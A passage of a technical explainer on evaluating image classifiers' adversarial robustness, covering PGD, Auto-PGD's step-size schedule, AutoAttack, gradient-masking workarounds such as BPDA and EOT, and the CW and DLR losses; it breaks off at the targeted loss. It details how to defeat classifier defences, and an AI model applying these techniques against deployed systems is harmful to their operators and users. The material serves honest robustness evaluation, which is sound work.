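# APGD, AutoAttack and latent-space attacks as tests of adversarial robustness

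## What does an adversarial attack measure, and why can the figure be too high?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Someone who knows how the network works can often make it choose the wrong class by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes. Researchers measure it by attacking the classifier and counting the pictures it still gets right. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020, became the usual test. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), an attack that follows the network's gradients and sets its own step size. Latent-space attacks use the network's hidden representations, the numbers it computes between the picture and the answer. With all of these methods, a failed attack is hard to interpret because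 the classifier may be robust or the attack may be poor.

### The classifier and the permitted change

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The network uses them to compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $y$ is the right class, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, which is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

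Tiny changes can do this because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a single linear score, $w^\top x$. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a shift of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, that comes to $96m$. Goodfellow et al. also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with a shift of 0.007 on its input scale, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

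A claim of robustness means little until someone states what the attacker may do. That statement is the threat model, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually any wrong answer, though a targeted attack aims at one chosen class. The capability is a limit, epsilon, on the distance between the original picture $x$ and the altered picture $x'$. Two distances are common:

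- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, but none by more than 8/255.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$. A limit of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by 0.5, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 each.

An adversarial example is a picture that has been changed by no more than a set limit, still has pixel values between 0 and 1, and is misclassified. The limit has to be small enough that the right answer does not change. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not respect such limits, but argue that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

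### Why the figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack. Researchers have often used the term to mean accuracy under one attack with a fixed step size, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such figures are especially sensitive to the attack's settings. Ideally, robust accuracy would measure the share of images that have no adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

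An attack can prove that an image has an adversarial example, but not that it has none. If the attack produces a misclassified image within the limit, anyone can check the result by measuring the change and running the classifier. If it produces nothing, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. The measured robust accuracy on a given set of images is therefore either equal to the true value or higher.

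Take ten test images. Before any attack the classifier gets images 1 to 9 right and image 10 wrong.

| Attack | Images it fools | Images still right | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1–9 | 90% |
| Weak | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 60% |
| Strong | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 6, 7 | 40% |
| Both, an image counting as lost if either attack fools it | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 6 | 30% |

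A researcher who ran only the weak attack would report 60%. The strong attack alone gives 40% but misses image 7, which the weak attack breaks, so combining the two gives 30%. The true figure could still be anything from 0% to 30%.

All this holds only if the attack keeps its changes within the limit. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected their first results because a bug had allowed changes ten times too large. The code ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. They fixed this by saving the finished pictures to disk and checking them with a separate program.

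Ordinary test accuracy can err in either direction, and more test images shrink the error. The error in robust accuracy comes from the search around each image, and it always makes the classifier look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this error the model's "obscurity" to an attack and defines it as $L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f)$. Here $L(\theta)$ is the average loss of a network with weights $\theta$ under the worst permitted change to each image, and $\hat L(\theta, f)$ is the average loss under the changes that attack $f$ finds. A good score may mean that a network has few adversarial examples, or that it has many and high obscurity.

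Only a proof can give a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained with such proofs in mind. The proof guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and the attacks lowered the measured figure to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. Few evaluations can include such a proof. According to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, verifying even a modest network was often computationally intractable.

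Even an exact figure would be an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

### Projected gradient descent

Most strong attacks search by gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that training also relies on, computes the whole list at once. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update for the L-infinity case as

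$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $L$ is now the loss on that one picture, and $S$ is the set of permitted pictures. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient: +1 where a brighter value would raise the loss, −1 where a darker one would. Under an L-infinity limit every value has its own allowance, so it pays to move them all equally, even those with a small effect. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far they move. The projection $\Pi_S$ then returns the picture to the nearest permitted one by clipping each value to within epsilon of its original and to the range from 0 to 1. (The name says descent although the attack climbs, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

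Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, with epsilon at 8/255 and the step size at 2/255. If the gradient's sign stays positive, four steps take the value to 0.531. A fifth would take it to 0.539, but the projection returns it to 0.531. Researchers usually start PGD at a random point within the limit, and often restart it several times, because the loss has many local peaks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is PGD with a single step of size epsilon, starting from the original picture.

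Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with attacks of different strength at a limit of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The ten-point drop from FGSM to twenty-step PGD is due only to the attack. Three years later Croce and Hein attacked the published model, which had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, and measured 44.04%. A weak attack can even produce an impossibly high figure. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that had tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, but an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey.

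They nonetheless conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, because when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on individual images, the final losses clustered tightly. They allowed that isolated higher peaks in the loss might exist. PGD still requires the user to choose a step size, whereas APGD does not. The conjecture is also of little help when a network's gradients do not lead towards its adversarial examples.

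PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker knows less and may perhaps only be able to submit pictures and read the answers, but can still succeed. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute model on a target's answers, used the substitute's gradients to alter pictures, and then submitted those pictures to the target. With 800 queries to each service, they made digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered pictures, respectively.

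Evaluators normally assume a white-box attacker, meaning one who is fully informed about the model and its defence. A defence that relies on keeping its method secret fails once the method leaks. Robustness to a fully informed attacker also implies robustness to less informed ones, but not the other way round. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when they attacked the network directly, and 64.2% when they made the adversarial images on a separately trained copy and then tested them on the original.

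That network was resistant because of adversarial training, in which PGD attacks the current weights at every training step and the network then learns from the altered images. The training objective is $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in S} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$, where the inner maximization searches for the allowed image $x'$ with the highest loss and the outer minimization searches for the weights $\theta$ that make this loss lowest on average.

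### Gradient masking

A defence can also stop PGD without removing any adversarial examples, by making the gradient useless. Papernot and colleagues named this gradient masking. One example they gave was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the class of the most similar stored picture. Its output is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so there is no slope for PGD to follow. But adversarial examples made using a smoothed version of the classifier still fool it.

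*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three forms of gradient masking and presents ways around each. It uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by the design of the defence itself.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step without a usable derivative or runs into numerical error. For example, a function that rounds each pixel value to a few levels is flat almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns zeros. Shattered gradients can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data so confident that they often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The limits of floating-point arithmetic then turned their gradients to zero, so the attacks made them look more robust than they were.

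The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the troublesome step. The attacker runs $g$ unchanged on the forward pass, so that the loss is the real one, and swaps in a smooth function that resembles $g$ on the backward pass only. Many defences of this type clean up the picture and return something close to it, $g(x) \approx x$. For those the identity function will do, and since its derivative is 1,

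$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step is then slightly inaccurate, and the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function on both passes would be simpler, but the attack would then target a different classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that this failed completely against one defence and worked far less well against another.

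Thermometer encoding shows how much BPDA can change a result. This defence replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, and 80% in combination with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these accuracies to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. With the encoding, the network had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

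**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that draw random numbers when they classify. One such defence resizes each picture at random and pads it at random before classification. A gradient for one draw shows the attacker how to beat that draw, and the next draw is different. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) raises the average loss instead. If $t$ is a random transformation from the distribution $T$, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, and a sample of $k$ draws approximates it:

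$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

EOT takes $k$ backward passes per step. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for physical objects, where viewpoint and lighting vary randomly. In 100 photographs of the paper's 3D-printed turtle, a classifier labelled the object a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2. The paper that proposed the resizing defence had tested it with an attack that used a small set of fixed random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

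**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies. The unrolled loop is in effect a very deep network, and the product of its many derivatives shrinks towards zero or grows without limit. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to pull a picture back towards likely natural images, has this problem. BPDA avoids it by skipping the loop on the backward pass. The attacker can also avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

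### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on the defenses in nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model set in its paper.

| Defence | Masking | Test set and limit | Accuracy left |
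|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet, L2 0.005 per pixel | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
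| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST digits, L2 0.005 per pixel | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 15% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the test sets and limits differ. Where a paper also proposed adding adversarial training, the table gives the result for the defence alone. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a full defence. Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It replaces each picture with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Adversarial examples exist among those pictures too, but the search for the nearest picture is imprecise, and its errors undid many of the attacker's changes.

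Uesato and colleagues reached similar results in the same year with a different attack, which estimates the gradient from the loss at pairs of nearby points instead of computing it by backpropagation. It cut PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from 75% to under 10%, and that of a denoising defence for ImageNet from 75% to 0%. Because two unrelated methods found adversarial examples where the original tests had reported few, the drop in accuracy is unlikely to be due to a quirk of either method.

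*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Zhang and colleagues examined a defence that combines random changes to the picture with a vote among the network's layers. The voting rule masks the gradient, so they took gradients from a copy that used a plain average instead, added EOT and ran many more steps. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

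## How does Auto-PGD choose its own step size?

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to cure three faults in the way researchers used PGD.

- **The step size is fixed.** Even on convex problems, which have no misleading local peaks, a fixed step does not guarantee that the search converges. On neural networks the result depends heavily on the value chosen.
- **The attack ignores its budget.** PGD takes the same steps whether it has 20 iterations or 1,000. The loss usually levels off after a few, so the number of iterations is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Extremely small steps delay the plateau but do not give better results.
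- **The attack does not react to progress.** It carries on in the same way whether the loss is climbing, stuck or bouncing up and down.

A poorly chosen fixed step can make PGD weaker than FGSM, the single-step attack it refines. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes such a case with classifiers for tabular security data. The researchers had followed a convention of dividing the largest epsilon by the number of steps, which gave a step of 0.01. When they tried other values, they found that PGD was weakest at 0.01. It grew stronger as the step grew, and did more damage than FGSM at steps of 0.05 and above.

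APGD starts with very long steps so that it can search the whole permitted set, and shortens them when too few steps increase the loss. The total number of iterations determines how long it searches before it can shorten its steps.

### The update

Let $f(x)$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, $\eta^t$ the step size at iteration $t$, and $\Pi_S$ the projection onto the permitted pictures, as in PGD. Under an L-infinity limit, each iteration of APGD computes

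$$z^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + \eta^t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x^t))\right),$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right).$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second combines three quarters of that move with a quarter of the previous one as momentum. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is an ordinary PGD step. Under an L2 limit, APGD uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign.

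The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of each pixel value's permitted range, so a step of that length moves the value to an edge of the range from any starting point.

With epsilon at 8/255, a pixel value can move at most 8 units from its original, where one unit is 1/255. If the attack starts the value at −4 and the gradient is positive, the first step of 16 units would take it to 12, and the projection returns it to 8. If the gradient then turns negative, plain PGD with the same step size would move the value to −8. APGD takes three quarters of that move, which is −12, and adds a quarter of the previous move of +12, which is 3, so the value becomes −1. Croce and Hein added momentum because the early steps are so long that they wanted each one to keep some of the direction of the last. If the gradient had stayed positive, momentum would have carried the value to 11, outside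 the limit, and the second projection would have brought it back to 8.

After every step, APGD checks whether the loss is the highest so far. If it is, APGD stores the image as the best one yet.

### Checkpoints and halving

The attack reviews its step size only at certain iterations, which Croce and Hein call checkpoints. With a budget of $N$ iterations, checkpoint $j$ falls at $w_j = \lceil (d_1 + \dots + d_j)\,N \rceil$, where $d_j$ is the length of interval $j$ as a share of the budget. The first interval takes up 22% of the budget, so $d_1 = 0.22$, and the rest follow from

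$$d_{j+1} = \max\{d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06\}.$$

Each later interval is therefore three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. At a checkpoint APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step there.

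Condition 2 detects a search that cycles without improving on its highest loss. If four small rises in the loss and one large fall keep repeating, 80% of the steps raise the loss, so condition 1 does not shorten the step even though the attack is making no progress. Condition 2 applies only if the step size was not reduced at the last checkpoint, which gives a newly shortened step one full interval before this test.

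Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the best image found so far and continues from there. With a smaller step it searches a smaller neighbourhood, and the area around the best image is the most promising one to search.

With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If epsilon is 8/255, the step size is 16/255 for the first 22 steps. Since 75% of 22 is 16.5, APGD halves the step size at the first checkpoint if 16 or fewer of those steps raised the loss. The table gives the threshold at each checkpoint and shows a made-up run on one picture.

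| Checkpoint | Steps since the last | Condition 1 holds at or below | Steps that raised the loss | New highest loss? | Step size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 16 | 15 | Yes | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 14 | 16 | Yes | 8/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 11 | 13 | No | 4/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 9 | 8 | Yes | 2/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 7 | 9 | Yes | 2/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 5 | 5 | Yes | 1/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Yes | 1/255 |
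| 99 | 6 | 4 | 4 | No | 0.5/255 |

Of the 16 steps before checkpoint 57, 13 raised the loss, so condition 1 does not halve the step size. But the attack had found no new highest loss since checkpoint 41, where it kept its step size, so condition 2 applies and the step size drops to 4/255. If every checkpoint halved the step size, it would end at a sixteenth of 1/255.

The same formula scales the schedule to the iteration budget. With 25 iterations the first checkpoint comes after 6 steps, and with 1,000 it comes after 220. In Croce and Hein's loss curves, runs with a larger budget raised the loss more slowly at first, because they explored for longer, but ended at higher values.

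In torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, Auto-PGD keeps a separate step size for each picture, so the step can shrink for one while it stays long for another in the same batch. The attack counts as successful if the classifier gets the picture wrong after any step, even if a later step undoes the mistake. Restarts from new random points are then used only on pictures where the attack hasn't yet succeeded. The library's default is 10 iterations, though, where Croce and Hein used 100. With 10 iterations, rounding puts a checkpoint after every step from the second onwards, which leaves hardly any room for exploration.

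### Tests against PGD

Croce and Hein first compared APGD with PGD on four adversarially trained networks, two for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images. PGD had the same momentum as APGD and ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$. APGD ran with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. It reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. PGD's loss levelled off below APGD's at every step size.

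The larger comparison covered 43 published networks with L-infinity defences. Croce and Hein ran six variants of PGD, using step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, each with and without momentum. All the attacks had 100 iterations and five restarts. They repeated the test with each of three objectives: cross-entropy, the CW loss (the highest wrong logit minus the right one) and the DLR loss (that same difference divided by a gap between logits). The PGD averages in the table are for the variant with momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$, which most often did best.

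| Objective | Networks where APGD matched or beat all six PGD variants | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW loss | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR loss | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The counts are a demanding test of APGD because they compare it with the best of six attacks, chosen separately for each network after the results were known. Few evaluators would run all six. However, the average gains are modest, between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points, and most of APGD's wins with cross-entropy were by less than half a point. On a typical adversarially trained network, a sensible fixed step does nearly as well.

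APGD mainly protects against a bad choice of step size, since no fixed step worked well in every case. The results for four CIFAR-10 networks, using cross-entropy loss and PGD without momentum, show how much the best step varied. The last column gives the result of the full AutoAttack ensemble for comparison.

| Defence | PGD, $\epsilon/10$ | PGD, $\epsilon/4$ | PGD, $2\epsilon$ | APGD | AutoAttack |
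|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| "Free" adversarial training (2019) | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% | 41.47% |
| Feature scattering (2019) | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Neural level sets (2019) | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 40.22% |

### Why APGD lost on masked gradients

With cross-entropy, APGD did worse than at least one PGD variant on 11 networks. The gap was negligible (under 0.1 points) on five of them and 2.2 to 6.8 points on the other six. On those six, the best attack was plain PGD with a step of $2\epsilon$, the longest tested. On most other networks, that step did clearly worse than the shorter ones. With the CW and DLR losses too, PGD beat APGD by more than a point only where $2\epsilon$ was the best fixed step.

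Croce and Hein think that these defences mask their gradients, so a step of $2\epsilon$ works as "an informed random search". It moves the image from one edge of the permitted set to another and occasionally lands on an adversarial example.

APGD starts with the same long step as PGD at $2\epsilon$, but it can shorten that step, while PGD keeps it for all 100 iterations. Where the gradient is misleading, many steps will fail to raise the loss, so condition 1 is likely to apply at the first checkpoint. APGD then takes shorter steps and searches more closely around the best image it has found, still using the misleading gradient. This explanation fits the pattern of wins and losses, but Croce and Hein present it as likely and did not test it separately.

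PGD beat APGD on the feature-scattering network, leaving 57.31% accuracy against APGD's 62.03%. Both attacks still greatly overestimated the network's robustness, because the true figure is at most 36.64%. But APGD can beat PGD even when gradients are bad. One of the 43 defences, from 2020, makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the picture changes. On that defence, APGD with cross-entropy left 32.38% accuracy and the best PGD variant left 34.19%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%.

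No step size could fix the failure in the last row of the table, so the objective has to change. On the level-set network, the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero for almost every pixel value, so every version of the attack barely changes the image and stops at 78.94%.

### Later tests and changes to the algorithm

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each by how close its results were to the best results of all the attacks combined, over the whole range of epsilon. Under L-infinity limits on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 97.5% and its targeted version 97.6%, the two highest scores. None of the attacks that ranked first in a category used a fixed step size.

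In the same benchmark, APGD's score varied between implementations, even though the method is called "parameter-free". The copy in ART, another attack library, scored 77.5% in a test where the original scored 97.5%. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, and the extra starts use up the allowance of passes. On ImageNet, the original scored 39.1% and the version in a library called AdvLib scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original defaults to cross-entropy and AdvLib to the DLR loss. APGD sets the step size automatically, but the objective, the number of iterations and the number of restarts still matter, and reporting only that APGD was run leaves out all three.

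The constants in the schedule look arbitrary, and Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) ran an automated search for better ones in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. The values they chose put the first checkpoint at 43% of the budget, which keeps the step size at its largest for almost twice as long as the original constants do. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the new values lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.21 points, and on one network they raised it by 0.01 points with one of the two losses tested. These tests used a different search direction from APGD's, so the best values for APGD may differ, but the schedule's performance does not seem very sensitive to its constants.

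Changing the direction of the steps gained more. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) kept APGD's step-size rule but replaced its gradient with a conjugate gradient, which is the current gradient plus a multiple of the previous search direction. The multiple depends on how the gradient has just changed. With five restarts each, the new attack found adversarial examples for more images than APGD did on 63 of 64 published robust networks. On about three quarters of the networks, a single run did at least as well as five runs of APGD. The gains were again small, about one percentage point or less on the CIFAR-100 networks, but they show that APGD can miss adversarial examples that another gradient attack finds with the same step-size rule. On the network for which they plotted the attacks' progress, APGD had almost stopped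 finding new adversarial examples early in the run, while the other attack was still finding them at the end.

Recent work still uses APGD's step rule. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, kept it and changed only the objective. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) adapts APGD to find the smallest change that fools a classifier, with an epsilon that varies by image during the run. Its version still halves the step at checkpoints and restarts from the best adversarial example. APGD also takes little compute, since each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD. Al-Najjar and Jelasity timed 100 iterations against a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network at about four and a half minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

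### What a PGD run looks like from the inside

APGD adjusts its step size according to how the loss changes during an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) tests whether those changes also indicate how robust a network is. The study trained a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothes, in three ways: on clean pictures, with adversarial training at an epsilon of 0.1, and with the same training at 0.2. It attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD, using a fixed step size of a quarter of epsilon and three restarts.

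| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Epsilon was the only attack setting that varied, and doubling it removed almost all the robustness of the network trained at 0.1. The paper also warns more broadly that robust accuracy is sensitive to the attack's configuration, but it bases this warning on earlier work, including that of Croce and Hein.

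The study also recorded every step of a single PGD run on 3,000 pictures per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at 0.2 differed by 60 points. The study concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differed by only 2.3 points and similar curves would be expected.

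Steady gradients are not a sign of a robust network. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two successive gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, which was more robust. The study found that the number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks most clearly.

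The study did not run APGD or vary the step size or the number of steps, so it cannot show whether adapting the step would have lowered the figures. Its conclusion also doesn't count against APGD's design, since APGD uses the loss only to set its step and still evaluates the network by the pictures it gets wrong. The study takes the levelling-off of the loss within 20 steps as a sign that 20 were enough. Croce and Hein's curves give reason to doubt that inference, because in their tests the loss also levelled off for PGD with a fixed step, yet APGD reached a higher loss on the same networks.

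## Why does the choice of loss change the measured robustness?

Every version of PGD and APGD measured 78.94% robust accuracy on the neural-level-sets network (Atzmon et al., 2019). This figure is far too high because the attacks missed many adversarial examples. The cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so it gave the attacks no direction to follow at any step size.

### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

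For a picture $x$ of class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

The second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1. Each bracket is the direction in which wrong class $i$ gains on the right class, weighted by the probability of class $i$. On a very confident network, all the weights are tiny. Under an L-infinity limit, this alone would not weaken the attack, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. But a computer rounds a small enough weight to exactly zero, and if every weight rounds to zero, the gradient has no signs for the attack to use.

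Suppose three classes have logits (300, 50, 20), with the true class first. Relative to the true class, the softmax function computes $e^{-250}$ and $e^{-280}$ for the other two, or about $10^{-109}$ and $10^{-122}$. Single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, cannot represent positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so the probabilities round to exactly (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is zero.

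Dividing the logits by 100 gives (3, 0.5, 0.2). This doesn't change the order of the classes for any picture, so the classifier makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. But the probabilities are now 0.875, 0.072 and 0.053, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

Rounding affects the gradient at much smaller gaps too. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate that in single precision the true class's entry in the gradient rounds to zero when its lead over all the other classes combined reaches about 16.6. The other entries don't round to zero until the lead reaches about 88. Between those two values, an attack still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the right one, so it can waste steps on changes that raise all the logits together. The paper studies training, not attacks. Its corrected formula computes the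 true class's entry from the others, which would fix the gradient for leads between 16.6 and 88 but not in the example above, where the gap is 250.

Croce and Hein confirmed that the scale of the logits was the problem with Atzmon and colleagues' network. They ran 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. The attack was ineffective without the division, and rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

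### The CW and DLR losses

An attacker can also avoid probabilities altogether. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, compares the logits directly:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i.$$

The CW loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no small probability multiplying it. Dividing the logits in the example changes the loss from −250 to −2.5. The direction of the gradient stays the same, but its size depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient.

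Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove that dependence:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x, y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit, $z_{(2)}$ the second highest, and so on. Adding a constant to every logit cancels in both differences, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant cancels in the ratio. The example gives $-250/280 \approx -0.893$ before the division and $-2.5/2.8 \approx -0.893$ after it. For a correctly classified picture the loss lies between −1 and 0.

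The denominator also affects which images the attack moves towards. Croce and Hein wanted to favour images on which the logit of one wrong class approaches that of the right class while the third-largest logit stays low. As a side effect, the attack can raise the loss just by lowering the third-largest logit. If the third logit in (3, 0.5, 0.2) falls to −1, DLR rises from −0.893 to −0.625, but the right class still leads by 2.5.

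A targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class $t$:

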